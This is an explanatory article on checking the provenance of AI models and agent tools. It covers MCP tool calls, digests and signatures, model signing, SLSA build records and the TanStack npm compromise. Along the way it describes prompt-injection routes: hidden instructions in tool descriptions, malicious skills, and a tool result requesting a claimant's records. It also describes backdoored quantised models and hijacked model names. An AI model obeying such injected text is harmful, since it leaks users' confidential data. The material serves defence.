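# Verifying the provenance and certification of AI models and tools before agents exchange data

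## What an agent needs to know before it trusts a model or tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, such as opening a file, sending an email or running a calculation, and ordinary software carries it out. The model reads the result and chooses again until it has finished the task. Few operators write everything their agent uses. One company might supply the model, another might supply the program that reads the calendar, and an unknown developer online might supply the program that converts documents. Some of these run on machines the operator will never see. A component is anything an agent relies on that someone else supplies. The relying agent is the agent that must decide whether to send data to a component or act through it.

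Verifying a model or tool means finding out, before sending it any data, where it came from, how its makers built, trained and tested it, and whether the version now running is the one somebody approved. Software engineers have worked on parts of this for decades, and their methods are good at establishing who made a file and that nobody has changed it since. An agent sending a confidential document also needs to know what the model or tool will do with it.

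### How a request reaches a tool

Suppose an insurer's claims agent is processing a claim for a knee operation in Lisbon. The hospital's four-page discharge letter is in Portuguese, and besides the operation it lists the claimant's medicines and an old psychiatric admission. The agent is about to send the letter to a translation tool. A translation company runs the tool on its own servers, and the tool passes the text to a language model developed by a third company.

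A tool is a program that the model can call. Agents usually find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard, and in July its maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The program that offers tools is an MCP server, which may run on the user's own computer or a remote one. The application that runs the agent is the host, and it opens one client, a small connecting program, for each server.

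The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out the exchange. The insurer's client sends the translation server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns a definition for each tool, containing a name, a plain-language description, the input format and sometimes annotations, which are labels such as "read-only". When a claims handler asks the agent to assess the claim, the host gives the model these definitions along with the handler's request. The model picks the translation tool and writes a call containing the letter's text. The client sends the call, the server runs the tool, and the third company's model translates the letter into English. The translation returns by the same route to the insurer's model, which reads it and continues with the claim. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

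The Model Context Protocol is designed so that the full conversation stays with the host and a server receives only what it needs. But a translation server needs the whole letter. The insurer's software sees the tool's definition and the returned English, while all the processing in between happens on other firms' machines.

Skills also bring outside material into the agent. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts the agent can run. At start-up, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user's request. It reads a skill's full text when a task seems to call for it. Microsoft's *Agent Skills* describes the same kind of package, which follows an open specification, so one skill can move between companies'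 products. The insurer might install a consultancy's skill for reading foreign hospital letters. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct an agent to send data out.

### Seven questions about the translation tool

Before the letter goes, the insurer would like answers to these:

1. Who supplies the component? A name in a tool definition is weak evidence. The specification asks only that tool names be unique within one server, and it warns that two servers may share a server name.
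2. Are its files unaltered? Somebody may have changed the tool's code after the translation company released it.
3. How was it built? Software passes through a build system that turns source code into a running program, and an intruder there can add what the programmers never wrote.
4. How was its model trained? The third company's model learned from some collection of text, which might include poisoned examples or other patients' records.
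5. What was it tested for? Good scores on news articles are thin evidence about discharge letters.
6. Is the approved version running? The insurer may have approved the tool in March, and the letter goes in October.
7. How will it behave with this data? It might render "no history of seizures" as "history of seizures", or keep a copy of the letter.

### Digests, signatures and logs

Most checks on the second question, and many on the others, rely on the digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the common method, produces 64 characters for any file, from a single word to a model of several hundred gigabytes. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the digest from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest as a given file. So if the translation company publishes the digest of its release and the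 insurer computes the same digest from its copy, the two files are the same.

A published digest doesn't protect against an attacker who can replace the file on the company's website, because that attacker can replace the digest too. A public-key signature solves this problem. The company keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key.

In a toy example of an RSA signature, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the digest of the release is 4. To sign, the company raises 4 to the seventh power, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the insurer cubes 16, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the same as the digest it computed from its own copy. If someone had altered the file so that its digest became 5, the comparison would fail, and the forger would need the private key to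 work out a matching signature. Anyone can find the private key in this example because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys commonly use a number of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in any useful time.

The insurer still has to know that the public key belongs to the translation company and not to someone using its name. A certificate authority is an organisation that checks an applicant's claim to a name, often just control of a web domain, and then signs a certificate, a small file that ties the name to a public key. Operating systems and browsers come with a list of authorities they accept, so the insurer's computer can check the key of a company it has never dealt with. The authority checks only who owns the key, so its certificate is not evidence that the company translates well.

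Authorities make mistakes, and thieves steal private keys. A signature made with a stolen key still passes verification. The remedy is to revoke the signature, credential or certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires, but somebody has to notice the theft first. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only record of signatures, makes theft easier to notice. The log's software computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until a single digest covers the whole log. Altering an old entry changes that final digest, so any outsider who kept the earlier value can show that the record has changed. Proving that one signature is among a million takes only about twenty digests, because doubling one twenty times gives just over a million. If the insurer's software accepts only releases that appear in the log, a thief has to publish the forgery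 where the translation company can see it, but the company must check the log to notice it.

### Why one answer does not settle the next

Provenance, attestation and certification mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Provenance is the record of where a component came from, who made it, what they made it from and which steps they followed. An attestation is a signed statement about a component that another party can check. Certification is an assessor's statement that a component met stated requirements when it was examined.

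The translation company might post a note that it built version 4.2 of its tool from certain source code on 3 March. The note is provenance, but an outsider cannot check it. If the build system signs the note and includes the digest of the finished program, the note is also an attestation. It still describes only how the tool was built, and the tool may translate badly. If a testing laboratory finds that version 4.2 met a stated standard for medical translation, that finding is certification. If the laboratory leaves out the digest, nobody can match its finding to a particular file.

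Model developers already publish a good deal of provenance information in model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, class the model card as a disclosure and not a verifiable credential, because nothing in it cryptographically ties the description to the model a company has deployed. The insurer could read the third company's card carefully and still have no evidence that it describes the model translating the letter.

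Even a good answer to each of the insurer's questions leaves something unverified. The certificate on the connection shows that the server belongs to the translation company, but the connection would look the same if an intruder had replaced the program on it. If the company shows that the program matches its signed release, the release could still contain a line that a compromised build machine inserted before signing. A sound build record addresses that risk, but it covers only the tool's code, and the translating is done by a model whose abilities come from training. A full training record would list the texts the model learned from, but nobody can tell from that list how it handles Portuguese psychiatric abbreviations. Tests can measure that, though only for the documents the testers chose and the version they had, and the company may since have switched to a cheaper model.

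Even proof that the tested version is running does not answer the seventh question. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Similarly, they note that a credential for a running program can prove that a trusted process is at the other end of a connection, but not what that process will do next. A translation tool with valid credentials could still forward every letter to the tool's developer, as a fake Postmark email server did with its users' messages.

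The earlier answers are still useful. A test from March is evidence about a call in October only if the insurer can show that the same program and the same model are doing the work. Identity gives the insurer someone to question or sue. But the insurer cannot predict the component's behaviour from these checks alone. Somebody must have observed how it behaves on material like the letter before the other checks can help the insurer apply that observation to a later call.

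### What agents change

An engineer usually chooses a library weeks before release, tests it, settles on a version and has a colleague review the change. An agent can choose a component during a task. The NSA lists this among the risks of MCP, whose specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. The seven questions then come up in the middle of a claim, and software has to resolve most of them within seconds.

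The model also chooses a tool by reading the supplier's description, without seeing the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them and found mismatches in 9.93 per cent. They counted a mismatch where the code did something other than the described function, or had effects the description left out. One of their illustrations is a weather tool that also stores each city the user asks about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Most mismatches were in function, especially where tools did less than described, and a small share of servers accounted for most of the problem tools. A language model made the comparisons, so the percentage includes that model's errors. Many of the mismatches look like outdated documentation, so even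 an honest supplier's description may be inaccurate.

The wording of a tool's description can affect whether an agent chooses it. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reported that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, both now old models, use it up to ten times more. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also warns that agents pick persuasively described tools more often. The programmer Simon Willison has drawn attention to attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions, which the model reads but the user normally does not see. Annotations can mislead too. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers conceded that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, which is why the specification has clients treat annotations as untrusted unless the server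 is trusted. The insurer therefore has to return to the first question, and even with a good answer, the label could still be false.

Finally, an agent often acts with its user's permissions. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identity, while the rest run them on shared keys or credentials inherited from people. The NSA describes how users of the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, gave its tools blanket access to act for them, so a compromised tool could read private code and publish it. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its wide authority to do something they could not do directly. The insurer's claims handler can open any claimant's file and approve payments, so an agent logged in as the handler can too. If the translation tool returns English text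 that includes a request for the claimant's earlier records "for context", the model that receives it is able to send them.

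## Signing model files

The insurer could keep the discharge letter off other firms' machines by downloading an open translation model and running it on its own servers. It could then check every byte of the model's files, which it cannot do with a model it reaches only over the internet. Developers usually share such files through a model hub, a website for uploading and downloading models. One hub, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models.

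Before loading a model from a hub, the insurer wants to confirm that the files are the ones the developer released. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way to show this, called OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that works for models of any type or size.

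### From three files to one signature

A model usually comes as a folder containing its weights (the numbers it learned in training), a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The signing software computes a digest for every file and writes the paths and digests into a list called the manifest. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key, then packs the manifest, the signature and the material needed to verify the signature into a bundle, a small separate file distributed with the model. Signing doesn't change the model's own files.

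In a toy model with almost nothing in each file, the manifest would hold the first and last columns of this table:

| File | Contents | SHA-256 digest begins |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 1 | 6b86b273 |
| Tokenizer | abc | ba7816bf |
| Weights | hello | 2cf24dba |

The insurer downloads the folder and the bundle. Its software checks that the expected developer signed the manifest, then recomputes the three digests and compares them with the list. All three match, so the model passes. If someone at the hub changes the weights from "hello" to "Hello", the new digest begins 185f8db3 but the manifest still lists 2cf24dba, so the model fails. Putting the new digest in the manifest doesn't help the attacker, because the developer's signature is valid only for the original manifest. In *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the software company Red Hat signs a copy of an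 IBM model, deletes its configuration file and gets a "Signature mismatch" error.

Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat points out that a user could then combine signed weights from one release with a signed configuration file from another, and every signature would still be valid. If the whole model is signed as one block, a one-line change to the configuration means processing the entire model again. With a manifest, a computer can hash the files in parallel, and a user who needs only some of them can check only those.

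The check covers the files as they are at that moment, and somebody could still alter them on the insurer's disk. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose members include Google, NVIDIA and Anthropic, therefore recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) verifying a model after download and again just before loading it into memory. This takes time with large models. Hashing a 131-gigabyte model at one gigabyte per second takes a little over two minutes, and some models exceed a terabyte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls checks on ordinary processors impractical at every stage of a model's life, and proposes moving the hashing to the graphics processors that run the model.

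### Whose signature it is

According to Red Hat, the bundle can carry the public key needed to check the signature. This is convenient, but a forger can replace the model, make a new pair of keys, sign with one and put the other in the bundle. Software that trusts whatever key it finds there will report success. The insurer has to learn from somewhere else which signer to expect, and the options in OpenSSF Model Signing differ mainly in what that involves:

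| Signing method | What the insurer must know beforehand | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key pair | The developer's public key | The developer's care of its private key |
| Self-signed certificate | That particular certificate | The same, since the developer vouches for its own name |
| Certificate from an authority | The authority's certificate and the developer's name | The authority's checks and the developer's care of its key |
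| Sigstore | The developer's exact login and the company that provides it | Sigstore, the login provider and the security of the developer's account |

Sigstore is an open-source signing service that lets developers sign models without having to guard a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate tied to that login. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest, and a transparency log records the signature and the certificate. When the insurer checks the model in October, the certificate has expired, but the log entry shows that it was valid at the time of signing.

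One of these keys is of little use to someone who steals it a day later. An attacker who steals the developer's login can sign new models, though anyone at the company who checks the log will see them. The insurer also has to specify the login it expects, because anybody with an account can get a valid Sigstore signature. If its software checks only that a model has a valid signature, it will also accept an attacker's model.

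A bare key works well for a hospital group that hands its public key to the insurer in person. Certificates and Sigstore are more practical for an agent that may need a model from a developer it has never dealt with, but the agent then has to find the right name instead of the right key.

### Compressed and fine-tuned copies

Many people who run models on their own machines never load the weights the developer signed. They use a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits (often 4 instead of 16) so the model fits on a smaller computer. Others fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples.

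Both kinds of copy fail verification against the original signature, as they should. If a volunteer compresses the toy model's weights from "hello" to "hi", the meaning is about the same, but the digest now begins 8f434346. The verifier cannot tell this honest change from tampering. CoSAI asks whoever alters a model to sign the result as a new artifact, with a record that links it to its parent. A single digest of the parent's manifest would be a natural way to identify the parent in that record.

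Only the volunteer's word links the compressed file to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who plants a backdoor during compression can also validly sign the result. The insurer could verify the link by compressing the original itself and comparing digests, but it would need the same inputs and settings the volunteer used.

To find out how often publishers disclose enough for this, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, in August 2026. Two had no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything the test required. The full-precision weights and calibration data were in principle available for 148, but no file or model card fully described the software environment used to quantise the model. GGUF has no field for that information, which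 partly explains why no repository met the test's requirements.

The environment matters because it affects rounding. The compression program picks a scale for each small block of weights, and to do this it computes many sums of the form a × b + c. Some processors compute each sum in one step and round once, while others take two steps and round twice. When two scales are almost equally good, the extra rounding can change which one the program picks, and therefore the bytes it writes. Liu and Tsai compressed the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux PC with default settings, and three of the four compression types they tried produced different files on the two machines. Changing one compiler setting made the files identical for all four types, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

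They also tried to rebuild eight published files from four repositories, all by the same publisher. Using the information on the model cards, they could reproduce one. After they added the missing compiler setting and the publisher's recipe for how much to compress each part, they reproduced seven on the PC. A publisher could therefore make many more of its files reproducible by disclosing a few more lines of information. The calibration data, statistics that guide the compression, were harder to reproduce. Recomputing them from the same text gave slightly different numbers and changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data, so publishers need to supply the original statistics.

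An exact match would show that the volunteer compressed the model honestly. If the original weights were malicious, it would faithfully reproduce the malice.

### How many models carry signatures

The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of the signing library soon afterwards, in early April, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that worked on the library.

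NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them. CoSAI would like developers to sign at the end of training as well, because an insider could alter a model between then and its release. The catalogue's signed models include a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but the insurer has to trust NVIDIA that they came from Meta's model. NVIDIA also tells users to fetch its certificate from the same online service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service when a user first downloaded a model could supply a fake certificate along with a fake model. A user who had saved the real certificate earlier would notice that it had changed.

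It is less clear whether Kaggle, Google's hub, has integrated signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists it among the hubs that have, but then describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. Developers upload a model as usual, and the hub signs it in the background under the uploader's Kaggle identity. This is probably the only way to get most developers to sign anything, because they don't have to do anything extra.

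Signing is optional on Hugging Face. Its repositories use Git, a program that tracks changes to files, and Git lets a user put any name on a change. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives Elon Musk's name as an example. Uploaders can prove authorship by signing their changes with GPG, an older signing program, and the site then shows a "Verified" badge, which unsigned changes lack. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced in June that automated build systems could upload models without a stored password. That makes it harder to steal a developer's access, but it doesn't give the insurer a signature to check.

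Even the GPG signatures are hard to check independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on Hugging Face's own badge because the site did not publish its users' public keys. An insurer in that position has to trust the hub's word about the signature, although signatures are meant to make that trust unnecessary.

Few uploaders used to sign their changes. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21 per cent. Only two verified organisations had any signed changes. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* also tracked daily signing rates on Hugging Face and three other registries, but both studies came out before OpenSSF Model Signing existed. Signing is also uncommon among programmers. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found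 that, in popular GitHub projects, 9.65 per cent of the changes people uploaded themselves were correctly signed. The share for models has probably risen since 2023, given NVIDIA's work, but it would have to rise enormously before an agent could refuse unsigned models and still have many to choose from.

### When a name changes hands

Without signatures, software usually identifies a model by its name on the hub. On Hugging Face, this is an account name followed by a model name, such as DentalAI/toothfAIry, an example invented by Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, they noticed that when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again.

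In their example, a larger company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so clinics' software keeps working and nobody edits it. Then a stranger registers "DentalAI" and uploads a harmful model called toothfAIry. The redirect stops, and the clinics' software downloads the stranger's model under the name it has always used. If DentalAI had deleted its account without moving the model, the clinics would at least have seen an error for a while.

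Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both services still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts, and Vertex AI marked them as verified by Google for deployment. The researchers registered an abandoned account name for each service and uploaded models containing code that opened a connection back to their own computers. Both services ran the code. On Vertex AI it reached only an isolated container, but on Azure it had the permissions of the customer's endpoint, which gave the researchers some access to that customer's cloud account. They removed the code after the demonstration. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim.

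After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models with deleted authors and blocking them. When the researchers published in September, they wrote that anyone who fetches a model by name alone was still at risk. Their first recommendation is to pin the model to a specific commit. Git computes a commit's identifier from the repository's contents, so someone who takes over the model's name cannot produce different files with the same identifier.

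A signature would also have stopped the attack if the clinics' software had required DentalAI's original key. Accepting any valid signature would not have been enough, since the stranger can sign too. When models are signed through the hub, as in the Kaggle experiment, the new DentalAI's signature would look just like the old one's if it identified the uploader only by account name and the hub let people reuse names. To prevent this, the hub would have to retire old names or put a permanent account number in the certificate.

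### How far current practice goes

A developer can still sign a bad model. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It treats each signature as a claim by an identified party, which users can choose whether to believe, and suggests that they withdraw trust from anyone who makes false claims. This works well for a signer with a reputation to lose, such as NVIDIA, but less well for an unknown developer, who can open a new account.

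CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity for model signing. At the first, a signature ties a model's files to whoever made them. At the second, signatures also link each model to the models and other materials it came from. The third adds signed, structured records of how the developer made and tested the model. Software can check these records against an organisation's rules before letting the model run.

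NVIDIA's signing in NGC reaches the first level. Most models on Hugging Face probably don't, unless habits have changed a lot since 2023. The signing library lets a developer sign a compressed or fine-tuned copy as a new model, but CoSAI says support for signed records of origin is planned for future releases. Sharif has proposed an internet standard that would link signed records from the training data through fine-tuning and compression to the model's answers, but the proposal is an individual draft, which anyone may submit. For now, an insurer that wants the second level for a quantised translation model would mostly have to ask the publisher for the missing details and repeat the compression itself.

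## Records of how a tool was built

The translation company's signature on version 4.2 of its tool shows that the company released those files. It doesn't show what happened during the build, when a computer combined the source code with the libraries it needs and turned them into the finished program. In the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, intruders installed malware on the build system that inserted malicious code during each build, so SolarWinds' programmers could have reviewed all their source code without finding it.

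Build provenance is a signed record of which build system made a software package, from which source and with which settings. The usual format comes from in-toto, a framework for signed statements about the steps in making software. An in-toto statement contains claims about a file, called its subject, which it identifies by digest. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an OpenSSF project, specifies the claims that a build record should contain.

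### Checking a build record

A simplified record for the translation tool might look like this, with the insurer's check beside each entry:

| Field | Record for version 4.2 | The insurer's check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Translation tool, digest beginning 2cf24dba | Same digest as the insurer's own copy |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted build service | A service the insurer trusts |
| Source repository | The translation company's official repository | The expected repository |
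| Branch | Main | The expected branch |
| Source version | Commit 9c41e7d0 | None, but an investigator can look it up |
| Build date | 3 March | None |

The build service fills in the record and signs it. The insurer's software checks the signature against a key it already accepts for that service, so it accepts GitHub's key for GitHub's builds but not for Google's. Then it makes the comparisons in the table. The repository and branch are external parameters, which are settings that people outside the build service can choose. SLSA advises verifiers to reject a record with any parameter they don't recognise, because an extra setting could change what the build does.

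Suppose a stranger copies the translation company's repository, adds a line that forwards every letter to another address, and builds the result on the same service. The build record has a valid signature and a digest that matches the stranger's program, and only the source repository is wrong. Software that checks only for a valid record will accept the program, much as software that accepts any valid signature will accept an attacker's model.

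So the insurer has to know beforehand what a good record looks like. The translation company could tell the insurer through an authenticated channel. Or the insurer could accept the first version and raise an alarm if a later record differs, which works unless the first version was already bad. In some ecosystems, such as that of the Go programming language, a package's name is the address of its source repository, so the insurer automatically knows the most important thing to expect in the record, which is where the source code should come from.

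If the tool runs only on the translation company's servers, the insurer has no file to compare with the record.

### What Levels 2 and 3 guarantee

A record is only as good as the system that wrote it. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels of assurance:

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record exists, perhaps unsigned | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
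| 3 | The service also isolates builds and protects its signing key | Tampering during the build |

Level 2 would have exposed the attack on Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the real one. The malicious file would have had no record from the expected build service, so users who checked for one would have noticed. Level 2 also protects against impostor packages, since an impostor can't get a record that points to the genuine repository.

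A Level 2 service doesn't have to keep builds separate. At Level 3, each build must start in a fresh environment, and builds that run at the same time must not be able to affect each other. One build must not be able to put false entries in a cache (files saved from earlier jobs for reuse) that another build will use. The steps that a developer writes must not have access to the key that signs the record. The insurer therefore has to trust every developer who can influence a Level 2 build. At Level 3 it trusts the company that runs the build service, although a malicious employee of that company could still defeat the protections.

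SLSA recommends Level 3 for most software releases, though reaching it usually requires significant changes to the build platform. On GitHub, developers currently reach this level by calling a shared build procedure instead of writing their own, which moves much of the trust to whoever controls that procedure. According to OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a talk for software-security engineers, most teams say "SLSA" when they mean Level 2. This usage caused some confusion in May 2026.

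### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications, published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. One of the libraries gets more than 12 million downloads a week, according to a security company cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), reports that the malicious versions were published under the project's legitimate publishing identity.

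SLSA's own analysis traces the attack through three weaknesses. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and one of TanStack's automated jobs ran the code in such proposals with the project's permissions. When the job ran the attacker's proposal, the code put altered files into a cache that the project's release job also used. When the release job next ran, it loaded those files, and the attacker's code took a short-lived identity token from the job's memory. The attacker could use that token to publish directly to npm and get valid signatures through Sigstore.

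Each malicious package therefore came with a build record that anyone could verify. The malware stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and other keys from machines that installed it. It was also a worm that looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware inside.

SLSA counted more than 170 packages reached by the worm, including some from the AI company Mistral. Infosecurity Magazine also lists version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python library, which programmers use to call the company's models, and version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, a library for checking a language model's inputs and outputs. An operator could have examined a Mistral model carefully and still sent data to it through a compromised library.

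The advisory told anyone who had installed an affected version that day to treat the machine as compromised. The damage varied. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the company's incident was confined to its GitHub environment and that the intruders did not reach customers' production systems.

### Whether Level 3 failed

StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build systems, said the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, and several reports repeated this. If that were right, SLSA's highest level would have failed to stop a fairly ordinary criminal campaign.

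The SLSA project agrees that the attestations were cryptographically valid but disputes that they reached Level 3. The build records that npm supports as standard reach Level 2. At TanStack, the attacker's code put files in the release job's cache, survived from one job into the next, and reached the signing identity, all of which Level 3 would have prevented.

SLSA is defending its own standard here, but the specification supports its argument. It bans one build from adding false entries to another's cache, which is almost exactly the TanStack flaw, and the ban predates the attack. A platform that enforced the ban would have blocked this route, but the project would still have made the original mistake of running strangers' code with its own permissions. SLSA doesn't assess that kind of setting at any level, and an attacker could have used it to steal other credentials.

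StepSecurity's broader point still holds after the correction. A build record shows which pipeline produced a package, but the pipeline may not have been doing what its owners intended. According to SLSA, Level 3 has much the same limit. It guarantees that the platform faithfully turned the source into the package, but not that the source or the build instructions were benign.

The dispute matters to the insurer because, under SLSA's scheme, its software finds a builder's level by looking it up in its own list. If that list had wrongly put GitHub's ordinary build service at Level 3, the software would have accepted the malicious packages. If the list had been correct and the insurer had required Level 3, the software would have refused them, along with every genuine TanStack package built the same way.

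### Why the expected builder was no help

SLSA usually advises checking that a record is valid and that it lists the expected builder and source. These checks catch an outsider using a copied repository, but they would have missed this attack because the attacker was working inside TanStack's real pipeline. The digest in each record matched the malicious package, because the attacker obtained the record for that package. The records also listed GitHub's hosted service as the builder, TanStack's own repository as the source, and the project's release procedure on its main branch as the workflow.

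Both runs that published malicious packages failed, because a test step found a problem after the packages were published. The build records didn't show this failure, and standard tools for verifying those records don't check whether the run succeeded. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes a package, and estimates that such an alert would have detected this attack within minutes.

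Such an alert takes little work to set up, but somebody has to respond to it, and a run can also fail for ordinary reasons after publishing a good package. An attacker who lets the run finish normally won't trigger it. At TanStack, the alert might also have reduced the exposure by less than the hours SLSA suggests. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, an outside researcher spotted the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, and the maintainers marked the versions as deprecated within the hour. Deprecation warns users but leaves the files available, and npm removed them only later that evening. To save hours, the alert would have had to speed up the removal as well as the discovery.

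### Reviews, rebuilds and summaries

SLSA's analysis also recommends signed evidence about the source code. The specification defines separate source levels, and the highest, level 4, requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch. The system that stores the code signs a statement that the review took place, and the insurer can demand this statement along with the build record.

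Requiring a second person to review every change is a good defence against someone who takes over one maintainer's account and slips in a bad change. It probably wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack, because the malicious code came through the cache and never had to enter the main branch. A statement that every change to the main branch had been reviewed would still have been true. Review also takes a second person's time, which a project with a single maintainer can't supply. SLSA acknowledges that it has no remedy for reviewers who approve changes without reading them, or for two reviewers who collude.

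Independent rebuilds address the TanStack problem more directly. Another organisation builds the same source on its own machines, which have never used the poisoned cache. Users can install the rebuilt package instead of the original, or compare the two. If the clean source produces a package whose digest begins 2cf24dba, but the published package's digest begins 185f8db3, something went wrong in one of the builds.

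The comparison works only if untampered builds produce identical files, and many don't. Liu and Tsai's compressed models differed between two computers only because of rounding. Somebody also has to pay for the second set of machines, and users who want the comparison must wait for the rebuild before installing. The rebuilders also need to be independent, since a flaw in software they all share could let an attacker compromise all of them.

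Rebuilding is even harder if the translation company keeps its code secret, because it would have to show the code to several outside builders or run several independent build systems itself. According to SLSA, the first option is unacceptable in many cases and the second is probably too expensive. A rebuild is therefore a more realistic demand for an open-source library than for a commercial tool.

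Even with good records, an agent with a few seconds to choose a tool can't examine them all. A SLSA build level covers a single build, not the libraries that went into it. The translation company could have built its tool on a flawless Level 3 platform on the evening of 11 May and included a malicious TanStack package. The record would still have been accurate, but it might not have listed the package, because even Level 3 requires only a best effort to list dependencies.

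A verification summary is meant to let the insurer's software check one signature instead of dozens. A verifier that the insurer trusts examines the build record, the source reviews and whatever else its policy requires, then signs a short statement of the result. The statement gives the package's digest, the verifier, the policy, the time of the check and whether the package passed. It can also count the dependencies at each level. In the made-up example in SLSA's format, a package at Level 3 has five dependencies at Level 3, seven at Level 2 and one at Level 1. A supplier can also use the summary to show that it passed without revealing the details of its build pipeline.

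Macaron, a tool from the software company Oracle, already issues these summaries. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* gives one reason to save and reuse the result of a full check, which is that the check can be expensive or inconvenient to repeat. A saved result can go stale, and the summary's value depends on the policy the verifier applied. A verifier that checked only the builder, repository and workflow would have passed all 84 malicious TanStack packages, and the insurer would have had a second valid signature on each one. The insurer would also depend on the verifier's judgement and on how well the verifier protects its key, which makes a popular verifier an attractive target.

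### When agents write the code

These methods rely on source code being a sound starting point. SLSA's build model defines source as something that people wrote or reviewed, and traces a package back no further. That starting point is less reliable when AI agents write much of the code. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites a statement by Google's chief executive in April that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. The figure had been 50 per cent the previous autumn.

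A programmer can explain a strange line of code months after writing it, but when an agent's session ends, often only the changed code remains. That code doesn't show which model wrote it, which tools the agent called or which web pages it read. If one of those pages contained hidden instructions, the resulting change may look like any other. SLSA allows trusted automation to work on a repository if no single party can influence the automation's identity or code, but an agent can meet that condition and still take instructions from the text it reads.

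SLSA recommends that two people review changes even when a robot makes them. This is sensible, but it uses up reviewers' time just as agents are speeding up coding.

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose also keeping a record of a coding agent's work. While the agent programs, a separate collector logs the prompts, the tool calls and their results. When the agent or a developer commits the change, the collector signs an in-toto statement whose subject is that commit. The statement includes the digest of every session log and identifies the model, the software that ran the agent, and the person accountable for the work. It can also list the tools, the guidelines the agent received and any reviewers.

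A gate then checks the statement before the change can go into the product. It verifies the signature and the digests, and blocks the change if the statement is missing. Simple rules can compare fields, such as whether the model is on an approved list. A language model or another automated judge reads the logs to assess questions like whether the agent kept to its task, and it will make some mistakes.

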